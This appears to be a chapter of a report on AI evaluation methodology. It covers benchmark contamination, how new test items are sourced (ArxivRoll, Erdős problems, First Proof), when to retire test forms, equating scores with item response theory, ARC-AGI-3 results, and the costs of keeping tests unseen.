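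Contest problems cost the evaluator almost nothing, because the organisers write them and many contestants look for mistakes. But new problems appear only when contests are held. AIME, an American school competition, has 30 problems a year, so the score of a model that solves 90% of such problems has a standard error of 5.5 points. Organisers also set the difficulty for people, and have no reason to raise it as models improve.

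The evaluator usually has to trust the cutoff date the developer reports. The developer may also fine-tune the model on text newer than that date.

### How ArxivRoll uses each test once

Research papers supply much more new text than contests do. Liang and colleagues built ArxivRoll, which makes multiple-choice questions from papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before journals publish it. They compare ArxivRoll to a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each secret key only once.

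Every six months, a program collects recent papers in eight fields, including computer science, biology and finance, and generates a private test from them. Liang and colleagues run the models on the test, then publish it so that others can check the results, and mark it as expired. An expired test can later become one of the public tests used for comparison.

The program takes a passage from a paper, discards it if it is too short, and makes one of three kinds of question:

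- **Sequencing:** it shuffles the parts of the passage, and the model picks the original order from four options.
- **Cloze:** it removes several sentences, and the model picks the arrangement that puts them back in the right gaps.
- **Prediction:** it removes the last sentence, and the model has to pick it out from three similar sentences in the same paper.

The answer key comes from the paper, so nobody has to write one. The first test, 2024b, used papers from April to September 2024 and had 8,474 questions in computer science alone. For 2025a and 2026a, Liang and colleagues used smaller sets of 1,107 and 1,121 questions across all eight fields to limit the cost of API calls.

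ArxivRoll's *rugged score* compares a model's accuracy on a public test, *P*, with its accuracy on the private test in the same field, *C*. For one pair of tests it is

2(*P* − *C*) / (*P* + *C*),

which is the gap divided by the average of the two scores. A model with 60% on the public test and 30% on the private one gets 2 × 30 / 90, or 0.67. Liang and colleagues average this over all pairs. They then add the same expression for the tests that have no counterpart, using the model's average public and private scores on those. A second rugged score measures how much the model's accuracy varies across the private tests, as a sign that its developer concentrated on some fields at the expense of others.

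A large rugged score does not establish contamination, because ArxivRoll's questions are not matched to the public ones. MMLU, one of the public tests, asks about general knowledge, while ArxivRoll asks about the order of sentences, so a model that has never seen either test could easily do better on MMLU. At best, a large rugged score shows that the gap between a model's public and ArxivRoll results is unusually large compared with other models' gaps.

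Even that comparison can go wrong if a model fails to answer in the required format. In the main experiments, models could write at most 50 tokens, and the grader accepted only an exact match. On 2025a, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 13.4%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, while a version with a tenth as many parameters scored 29.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.2%. Both write out long reasoning before they answer, so they may have reached the token limit first. On 2026a, DeepSeek-R1 responded to only a third of the questions but got 43% of those right. When *C* is close to zero, the formula gives a value close to 2, its maximum for a pair, so a formatting failure would look like extreme cheating.

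The ranking has a similar problem because it leaves out empty responses. Kimi K2.6 came first on 2026a with 70.8% accuracy, although it responded to only 7.9% of the questions. Liang and colleagues mark such results with a warning and also publish accuracy over all questions, which was 5.6% for Kimi K2.6.

### Do ArxivRoll's questions measure a useful ability?

Liang and colleagues tested whether random choices in generating the questions affect the result. They generated the computer science part of 2024b 32 times from the same papers and gave each version to Llama3-8B, a small open model. Its highest and lowest accuracy differed by about 2.5 points, and the standard deviation was below 1 point.

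That result is weak evidence of the questions' quality, because Llama3-8B did no better than guessing. It scored 23% on sequencing, 18% on cloze and 25% on prediction. Random guesses on the 2,931 four-option sequencing questions would give a score with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so meaningless questions would have looked just as stable. A more useful test would repeat the experiment with a model that scores well above 25% and with different papers, as the next test will use new ones.

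The comparison with Chatbot Arena is better evidence. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

| ArxivRoll question type | Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Pearson correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Cloze | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Prediction | 0.73 | 0.69 |

These figures suggest that stronger models tend to do better on ArxivRoll. But larger and newer models tend to do better on almost any test, so a correlation of this size doesn't show which ability the questions measure. For cloze, the two sets of scores share only about a quarter of their variation (the square of the Pearson correlation).

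Few people need a model to put the sentences of a paper back in order, so the score is useful only if it predicts something else, such as how well the model follows an argument. Scores on the sequencing and prediction questions may do this to some extent. On 2026a, GPT-5.5 got 56% of the sequencing questions and 74% of the prediction questions right. It got only 29% on cloze, barely above guessing, and other leading models did about as badly. The low cloze scores probably reflect flaws in the questions, because two sentences can often swap places without harming a paragraph, but the answer key accepts only the author's order.

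The answers are also less secret than the comparison with a one-time pad suggests. The questions are private until the test, but each paper, with the original order, is online once its author posts it. Liang and colleagues ran 2024b on some models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose developers could have trained them on the papers. ArxivRoll therefore needs a cutoff date as much as LiveCodeBench does.

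### Forecasts and unsolved problems

The answer to a question can't be in the training data if nobody knows it yet. A forecasting test therefore uses questions about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

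Forecasting scores are noisy because the outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one model always says 70% while another always says 80%. The first model's average Brier score will be better by only 0.01, and detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 660 independent questions. Real questions are seldom independent, because a single election or financial crisis can decide many of them at once. The evaluator also has to wait for the outcomes, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Once the outcomes are known, the questions are useless for testing any model trained on news of them.

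Evaluators can score solutions to unsolved maths problems without a wait if a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for difficulty and importance from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

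GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. A score of two against zero is weak evidence by itself that one model is better, since chance would produce a split this uneven about half the time. Repeated attempts were more informative, because GPT-6 Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved three more with larger budgets, but all the extra attempts raised the total cost from about $20,000 for the official run to more than $220,000.

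The Lean requirement simplifies grading, but models must also write their proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could therefore find a solution and still score zero. A mistake in translating a problem into Lean could also make it much easier, so a model could get credit without solving the original problem. Fifty of the translations came from an existing project, and AI produced the other 18.

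A problem that seems unsolved may already have a solution. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list contamination as the one weakness of AI maths results that controlled testing doesn't fix, because it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. A developer may also have an unpublished solution that its own model found earlier.

The stock of unsolved problems can shrink quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. At the same rate, a test with 68 problems would lose four in a day.

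Epoch AI plans to leave out problems whose solutions appeared before a model's training cutoff and to compare all models on the rest. This removes leaked answers but also earlier models' successes. If GPT-6 Astra's five solutions are in a later model's training data, the comparison will use only the 63 problems that GPT-6 Astra failed, so it can show that the later model is better but not that it is worse. Epoch AI notes that a later model's failure on a problem an earlier one solved would still be informative.

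### First Proof

Mathematicians regularly solve problems some time before they publish the solutions. A test can use these problems before the papers come out, and the evaluator knows that each has a solution, which is not the case for an unsolved problem. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten such problems in *First Proof* in February. They kept their solutions encrypted until 13 February, giving the public about a week to try the problems with AI.

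Encryption kept the solutions secret but couldn't stop people from helping the models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems. The company disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this help a breach of the project's rules. The organisers had not enforced any rules or graded the solutions.

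For the second batch, they ran every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the process:

1. Contributors supplied problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to show the problems to any AI system except under zero data retention, and not to work for AI companies from March to September.
2. In April they tried the problems on several leading models under zero data retention. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper that led quickly to the answer.
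3. An expert checked each human solution, and the organisers chose ten problems.
4. From 28 May to 1 June, they ran four AI systems for up to 24 hours each, with no human help.
5. Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each solution had two or three referees.
6. On 10 June the organisers published the problems, the solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

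Publishing so soon reduced the risk from API logs, because the test would be public before a 30-day log expired. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available with zero data retention, so the organisers left it out of the April trial. They included it in the final test, which gave OpenAI all ten problems, but only about ten days before everyone else got them.

The April trial also made the comparison less fair. The organisers kept only problems that the trial models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed to solve. Momus, one of the four systems in the final test, was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it faced problems that its base model had already failed. Technical faults also disrupted Momus's run.

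At least one system solved each of seven problems, needing at most minor corrections. The systems did best on problems that resembled published work, and the age of the idea did not matter. Richard Schwartz, one of the contributors, had adapted a problem from his result on Möbius bands so that models could not apply his published theorem directly. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof into the new setting, and some used his labels without citing him. Although the problem was new, its main idea was already in the literature. By contrast, no system made substantial progress on a problem from a paper that Larry Guth had written years earlier as a postdoc but never published.

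The third batch, in October, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a system that makes many calls to several models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two fewer in June. The problems were different, so part of the rise could be due to easier questions, and the organisers did no *equating*, a statistical adjustment that puts scores from different forms of a test on one scale. Ten problems are also too few for a precise score, since nine out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

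Every problem in the third batch was solved by at least one system. The next batch is due in January 2027, and new problems of the same difficulty may no longer distinguish between the best systems.

### Is the supply really unlimited?

A program can generate as many questions as an evaluator wants, but someone still has to find the faulty ones. Liang and colleagues filtered the questions automatically and then had two people review them. Reading the 8,474 computer science questions in ArxivRoll's first test once, at one minute each, would take 141 hours. Checking only a random sample would leave most of the faulty questions in the test. When questions are made from a template, a reviewer can check the formula once but also has to look for combinations of values that make no sense, such as a person giving away more pencils than they bought.

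| Source | Cost of one more item | Novelty | Difficulty | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Almost nothing after someone has checked the template | Low, because only details or the arrangement of steps change | Adjustable, but practice makes the pattern easier | Good for calculation and formal logic |
| Contest problems | Almost nothing for the evaluator | Moderate, since a problem may reuse an old idea | Set for human contestants | Good for contest skills, less certain for everyday work |
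| ArxivRoll | Almost nothing, plus checking | New text in three fixed formats | Partly due to ambiguous answers | Doubtful, especially for cloze |
| Forecasting questions | Little to write, but a wait for the outcome | High | Limited by chance in the events | Good for forecasting |
| Unsolved problems | Little to choose, but up to $300 per attempt in Epoch AI's test | High, unless an old paper contains the answer | Too hard for most models | Good for research maths, but Lean adds a second task |
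| First Proof | Hours to months of research, plus expert referees | High, though some problems resemble published work | The best systems already solve most of them | Close to one part of a mathematician's work |

Items that are easy to generate are good enough for some purposes. For example, an evaluator can use new template questions every week to check whether a model can still do arithmetic after an update. Supporting a claim that a model can do research requires problems like those in First Proof, which are scarce. The project has produced about ten problems every four months. At that rate, it would take more than 40 years to collect the 1,300 items needed to detect a 5-point gap between two tests at 70% accuracy.

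## Retiring items and keeping scores comparable

Problems like First Proof's are too scarce to discard without good reason, so an evaluator has to decide how long to keep using them. Examination boards faced the same decision when they moved their tests to computers.

### Exposure control in human exams

A computer-adaptive exam chooses each question based on the candidate's answers so far, giving a harder one after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. This lets it measure ability with fewer questions. But candidates take the exam on many different days, and the computer draws all their questions from one pool. Unless its choices are restricted, it keeps picking the few questions that are most informative about candidates at a given level.

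The GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study, had this weakness in 1994. Kaplan, a company that coaches candidates, sent about 20 employees to take the computer version and memorise as many questions as they could. Kaplan gave the questions to Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, and said it wanted to expose the flaw. ETS briefly suspended the computer test and sued Kaplan. One candidate remembers little, as the Berlin exam data suggest, but 20 people who combine their memories can reconstruct many of the most frequently used questions in a small pool.

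Sympson and Hetter, two researchers at a US Navy centre, had described a way to limit this in 1985:

1. The exam's makers choose the largest share of candidates who may see any one question, *r*, such as 20%. They give every question a control number *K*, which starts at 1.
2. They simulate the exam with thousands of imaginary candidates. When the computer selects a question, it presents it only with probability *K*. Otherwise it sets the question aside for that candidate and selects the next best.
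3. For each question, they work out *S*, the share of candidates for whom the computer selected it.
4. If *S* is above *r*, they set *K* to *r*/*S*. If not, they set it to 1.
5. They check that at least as many questions have a *K* of 1 as the exam contains, and raise the highest values to 1 if necessary. This ensures that no candidate runs out of questions.
6. They repeat the simulation until the highest exposure rate settles close to *r*, then use the final values of *K* in the real exam.

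A question that the computer selects for half the candidates gets a *K* of 0.4, so 20% of candidates see it. The simulation has to run several times because holding back one question makes the computer select others more often.

The pool's size limits how low *r* can go. If a 30-question exam draws on 300 questions, the average question reaches 10% of candidates, so no setting can keep every question below that rate. A question with a low overall rate can still be heavily exposed within one group. For example, a very hard question could go to every candidate in the top tenth and have an overall rate of only 10%. Later versions of the method therefore set separate limits for each level of ability.

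Exposure rates matter less for AI tests, because one company's log can hold an exact copy of every question it receives. To limit how much each log holds, an evaluator could send each company a different random fifth of a question bank. But the models would then have taken different tests, so their scores would need adjusting before anyone could compare them.

Some makers of human exams disclose entire forms. A 1979 New York law required the makers of admission tests such as the SAT to let candidates see the questions that counted towards their scores, with the answers. A released form becomes practice material, so the test maker has to write a new one. The law did not cover unscored questions, so ETS could keep those secret and use them to compare one form with the next.

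### What should trigger retirement?

The simplest way to decide when to retire a test is to set a date. ArxivRoll's tests expire after six months, and ARC Prize releases a new version roughly every year. A date is easy to announce in advance, but time alone doesn't expose a test, so a form that nobody has used for two years is still unseen.

Counting uses addresses the cause of the problem more directly. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards take this approach furthest. They normally do not rank a company's second model on a test set that its first model has already received.

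OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. On 23 February 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test because of a suspected leak. Over the previous six months, the highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. This slow progress did not by itself justify retiring the test, but it led the company to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. Its audit then found both memorised solutions and faulty tasks.

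Nobody can fully retire a public test, because anyone with a copy can keep using it. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still has a results page for it. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it lasted only until July.

If scores on the hidden items rise relative to scores on the public ones, the hidden items may have leaked, even if nobody has traced a leak. If the public scores rise faster, developers have probably tuned their models to the public items, and the hidden form is still sound. On small sets, the gap between the two scores is noisy for a single model, so an evaluator should look for the same change in several models before retiring a form.

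Saturation is a reason to stop using a test to rank the best models, but the test can still show whether a cheaper model or a software update performs as well as they do. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's makers decide during its design how they will revise or retire it. An early plan makes it harder for them to keep a famous test going just because people still cite it.

### How many times can an evaluator use a form?

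Suppose each use of a form leaks it with probability *h*, independently of the other uses, and a leak adds *g* points to later scores. A second leak adds nothing more. After *m* earlier uses, the chance that the form has never leaked is (1 − *h*)^*m*, so the expected inflation is

*g*(1 − (1 − *h*)^*m*).

With *h* at 2% and *g* at 30 points, the expected inflation is 1.8 points after three earlier uses and 2.3 after four. An evaluator who can accept up to 2 points of inflation may therefore give the form four times.

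| Chance that one use leaks the form | Times the evaluator can give it | Expected inflation at the last permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 1.8 points |
| 2% | 4 | 1.8 points |
| 5% | 2 | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 1 | 0 points |

At 10%, a second use would already bring an expected inflation of 3 points, so the form is good for one use only.

The evaluator rarely knows *h*, because a company may not notice a leak and has little reason to report one. Even if the evaluator knew that 50 earlier uses had caused no leaks, *h* could still be as high as 6%, and at that rate the form could be used only twice. Showing that *h* is no more than 2% would take about 150 uses without a leak.

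The value of *g* matters just as much. Spiesberger and colleagues' planted leak added 13 to 17 points to scores on the leaked items. With *g* at 15 and *h* at 2%, the evaluator could give the form eight times. As models improve, *g* usually shrinks, because memorising the items adds little to the score of a model that can already solve most of them.

Only uses that could have affected the model's training count towards *m*. If an evaluator tests ten companies' finished models in the same week, none of those models can have been trained on that week's questions, so all ten tests have the same *m*. Repeated runs through one company's API also add little. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six reasoning levels under two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it sees and remembers). That makes twelve runs of the semi-private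 games through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI would have needed only one to keep the games if it had wanted to.

Because expected inflation is an average, it can hide a rare but serious error. At the fourth use with *h* at 2%, there is a 94% chance that nothing has leaked and a 6% chance that the score is 30 points too high. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard. If the score will decide whether a company can release a dangerous model, it is safer to limit the probability of a leak instead. A 5% limit would allow three uses, and a 1% limit only one.

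### Why private tests saturate too

Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, even in a comparison balanced for age, and concluded that test makers should not rely on private test sets alone. But the study included only four private benchmarks, so this finding is very uncertain. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true share among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

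The study also does not show that secrecy is useless, because its index measures how close the top five scores are, not whether they are inflated. Suppose the five best models all score about 95% on a public test because they trained on it, and another five reach 95% on a private test through ability. Both tests are equally saturated, but a buyer can use only the private scores to judge what the models can do. Secrecy is meant to make scores believable, and even a test with believable scores will saturate when models master the task.

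Age and test size were the factors most consistently linked to saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Age also combines several causes, since an older test has had more time to leak, developers have had longer to tune models to it, and models have improved.

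The link with size is partly built into the index, which divides the gap between the top scores by its standard error. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is 0.96 for a test with 400 items and 0.66 for one with 40,000. With identical scores, the smaller test counts as very highly saturated and the larger one as only moderately saturated. Larger tests do separate close models better, but the study can't show that they stay useful longer for any other reason.

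### ARC-AGI-3's first nine months

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The test consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs on each level relative to the number people needed when they first played it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than this human baseline.

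| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

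The launch figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

In the spring, the models could identify what their actions did but couldn't use this to work out how the game worked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how they mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game with a wrong assumption about what clicking did, then kept that assumption in the second level and never recovered.

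Part of the difficulty came from the harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

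News coverage compared that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. Scores on the two sets differ even for the same model in the same harness. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize now reports two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each company designed for its own models. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objects to software built for the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings available to every API customer, provided the report states them and their cost.

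Both scores are useful, but a comparison over time has to use the same one throughout. Between July and September, OpenAI's best score under the standard harness rose by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Comparing the July score with September's 99.9% would add another 37 points that come from the change of harness. The choice of score also affects whether the test looks saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, yet in December three leading models' scores under the standard harness still differed by more than 30 points.

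### Better reasoning or practice with the format?

A system can score this high without leaked games. ARC Prize's Kaggle competition decides its final ranking on fully private tasks, and entries run without internet access. Faisal reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another offline entry, built on an open model, that reached 75.56 on the running leaderboard. These results don't rule out a leak to a commercial developer.

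Hiding the items gives little protection against practice with the format, and the competitors designed their systems for this kind of game. Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can overfit to a private set without seeing any of it if the public and private tasks are very similar. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older grid puzzles, its reasoning matched numbers to colours as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They could not tell how much this familiarity helped.

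An outside test of Claude Opus 5, which was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, suggests a similar effect on that benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the model's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

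Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. He is right that two games are too few to draw a conclusion from. The smaller overall gain on Witness is harder to dismiss, although the two tests use different scales and Witness may be harder to improve on.

GPT-6 Astra's play looks like more than memorised habits. Under the Provider Adapter harness, at its highest reasoning level, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for each game to track objects and plan moves. But a developer can use similar games to train a model to play efficiently, and ARC-AGI-3's games all have fixed rules and definite goals. Most likely, the model's reasoning has really improved, and the improvement shows most in the kind of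 game that developers could train it on.

Separating the two causes would take a test in a new format. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with the aim of testing whether models can come up with new ideas. But nobody will be able to say what ARC-AGI-4 score corresponds to a given score on ARC-AGI-3.

### How equating works

Two forms with the same format still differ in difficulty, so 70% on one may take more ability than 70% on the other. Equating corrects for this, usually with *anchor items*, which appear on both forms. Suppose model A takes the 2026 form, model B takes the 2027 form, and both score 70%. On the anchor items, A gets 60% right and B gets 72%. B is probably the better model, and the 2027 form is probably harder.

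With only two models, this is little more than a guess, because a 12-point difference on 30 items has a standard error of about 12 points. Examination boards therefore combine the answers of many candidates, often using *item response theory*. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each test taker has an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b*. The probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))).

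If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

Only the difference between *θ* and *b* matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Evaluators often set it at the average ability of the models they have tested. The next year's models may be stronger, and their average then becomes the new zero. Anchor items show how far apart the two zeros are:

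1. The evaluator fits the Rasch model to each year's results separately.
2. It compares the average difficulty of the anchor items in the two years. Suppose this was 0.5 in 2026 and −0.7 in 2027. The items are the same, so the 2027 models must be 1.2 units stronger on average.
3. It adds 1.2 to every ability and difficulty from 2027, which puts them on the 2026 scale.

A model with an ability of 0.3 on the 2027 scale then has an ability of 1.5 on the 2026 scale. It would have a 73% chance of solving a 2026 item with a difficulty of 0.5, even if it had never taken the 2026 form.

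More complex versions also estimate how sharply each item separates strong test takers from weak ones, so the evaluator has to stretch the scale as well as shift it. These versions need far more data. Exam boards often have hundreds or thousands of candidates for each form, but an AI evaluator may have only 20 models, several of them closely related, so its estimates of item difficulty will be rough.

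Equating also requires the two forms to measure the same ability. On 24 July 2026, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. No adjustment can put the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores on one scale, because ARC-AGI-2 scores finished grids while ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in a game.

The testing conditions have to match too. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly although the tasks were the same. Epoch AI retested key models, and its default graph leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

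### Comparing scores without reusing secret items

Evaluators reuse anchor items to compare scores over time, but keeping a test secret requires new items. An anchor item has to appear at least twice, and by its second use some companies have already received it.

Leaked anchors distort the scores of all models, including those that never trained on them. Suppose a leak makes the anchors look half a unit easier than they are. In the example above, the evaluator would mistake this for extra ability and add 1.7 to every 2027 model's result instead of 1.2. A model with a true 50% chance of solving a particular 2026 item would then appear to have a 62% chance.

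Examination boards look for anchor items that have become much easier than the other anchors, and drop them. This works if only a few items have leaked. But a company that logs a test has all the anchors at once, and if they all become easier together, the leak looks like an improvement in the model.

Using each anchor item only twice limits the risk. The second form shares some items with the first, the third shares a different group with the second, and so on. But each link adds error. If one link has a standard error of 1.5 points, a comparison across nine links has a standard error of 4.5 points.

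The evaluator can also do without anchors by writing all the items at once and dividing them into forms at random. The forms then have the same difficulty on average, and no item has to be used twice. With 500 items in each form and an accuracy of 70%, chance differences in score between two forms would have a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. Sorting the items by topic and expected difficulty before dividing them would reduce this error. The method works only until the original items run out.

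Unlike examination boards, AI evaluators can also give a new form to an old test taker that has not changed. If ten older models score 6 points lower on the new form than on the old one, the new form is about 6 points harder for models of that ability. This comparison works even if the two forms share no items. Some older models may have trained on the old form after it leaked, so the evaluator should choose models that finished training before anyone outside had seen it.

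Commercial models are poor choices for comparing the old and new forms, since every run sends the new form to a company, which may also withdraw the old version of the model. An open-weight model can stay on the evaluator's own machine indefinitely, and testing it there exposes nothing. But it may be too far behind the best models. If it scores 0.5% on the old form, its scores can't show whether the new form is harder. Even with a moderately good model, the items it gets wrong may differ from those that are difficult for a stronger one.

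That limitation is easing as open systems improve. The winning entries in the 2026 ARC Prize competitions are open source and can run offline. If ARC Prize made a second set of games in the ARC-AGI-3 format, it could run those entries on both sets to compare their difficulty, without sending any games to an outside company.

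## Budgeting a finite supply of unseen tests

A second set of games would let ARC Prize keep testing if the first leaked, but someone would have to design it. How often an evaluator can afford to replace a test form depends mainly on how much each item costs.

### What an item costs

Questions written by a language model cost very little. *FinInteract* (2026), a test of ambiguous questions about company finances, cost about $0.31 in API fees per accepted question, although only about one candidate passage in nine produced one. That figure excludes the cost of having people spot-check 10–20% of the questions.

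Expert work costs far more. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that experts' time reviewing GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, cost $566,296. With 30 tasks per occupation, that is $429 a task. The full cost is probably higher because the estimate excludes the time experts spent writing the tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports that software maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in FrontierCode, a coding test. At $100 an hour, each task would cost over $4,000. *EternalMath* (2026) reports that Humanity's Last Exam offered a prize pool of $500,000 and drew nearly 1,000 experts.

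Professional exams have similar costs. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) examines the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American schoolchildren. NAEP pays $1,000 to $2,500 to write and review a multiple-choice item, and an average of about $3,700 per item overall. It rejects about half of its new items after trying them out on pupils, so each item it keeps costs about $7,400, plus the cost of the trial. The panel considered this unusually expensive. In other programmes, writing, reviewing and trying out an ordinary item costs from a few hundred dollars to just under $3,000.

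AI tests contain faulty items too, as FrontierMath's errors showed, so an evaluator should budget for checking and replacing items as well as writing them.

AI developers also buy tasks for training, so tasks have a market price. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, questioned 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about these purchases. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. An illustrative price of $500 an item is therefore somewhat low for expert work.

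### Three budgets for the same year

Suppose an evaluator wants to report each model's success rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of items it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05²,

where *p* is the true success rate. The result is largest when *p* is 50%, which gives 385 items. Four developers each release six models a year, so the evaluator has to run 24 tests.

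If the evaluator never reuses an item, it needs 24 forms. If all four developers can take the same form once each, it needs six. It needs only two if it can give each form to the same developer up to four times, the limit calculated earlier for a 2% chance of a leak and a 30-point effect. In each case it also keeps one unsent form in reserve.

| Policy | Items in use | Cost at $500 each | Cost with a reserve form | Assumption about leaks between developers |
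|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reuse an item | 9,240 | $4,620,000 | $4,812,500 | None |
| Give each form once to each developer | 2,310 | $1,155,000 | $1,347,500 | No form reaches a competitor before the competitor's test |
| Give each form up to four times to each developer | 770 | $385,000 | $577,500 | No form reaches a competitor during the months it is in use |

The evaluator would hardly need the second policy's assumption if it tested all four developers' newest models in the same week. Developers rarely release models so close together, so some scores would appear up to two months late. If the evaluator instead tests each model at release, the last developer's model is tested on a form that three competitors have already received. If each use had a 2% chance of leaking the form and every leak reached all the developers, the last score would be inflated by 1.8 points on average.

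The four-use policy depends much more on leaks staying within one company, and it assumes that a company's logs seldom reach its own training data. If each leak affects only the company where it happened, the expected inflation at the fourth use is 1.8 points. If every leak reaches all four developers, earlier uses by competitors count too. Even if all four are tested in the same week each time, a form would have had 12 earlier uses by then, and the expected inflation would be 6.5 points, which is more than the evaluator's target margin of error. Using the same two forms three times each, instead of one four times and the other twice, reduces the two figures to 1.2 and 4.5 points.

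The second policy is the best default for expert-written items. It costs about a quarter as much as never reusing an item, and testing everyone in the same week gives nearly the same protection. Never reusing an item makes more sense when items are cheap. At *FinInteract*'s price, 9,625 questions would cost about $3,000 in API fees, although someone would still have to check them.

### The cost of running the test

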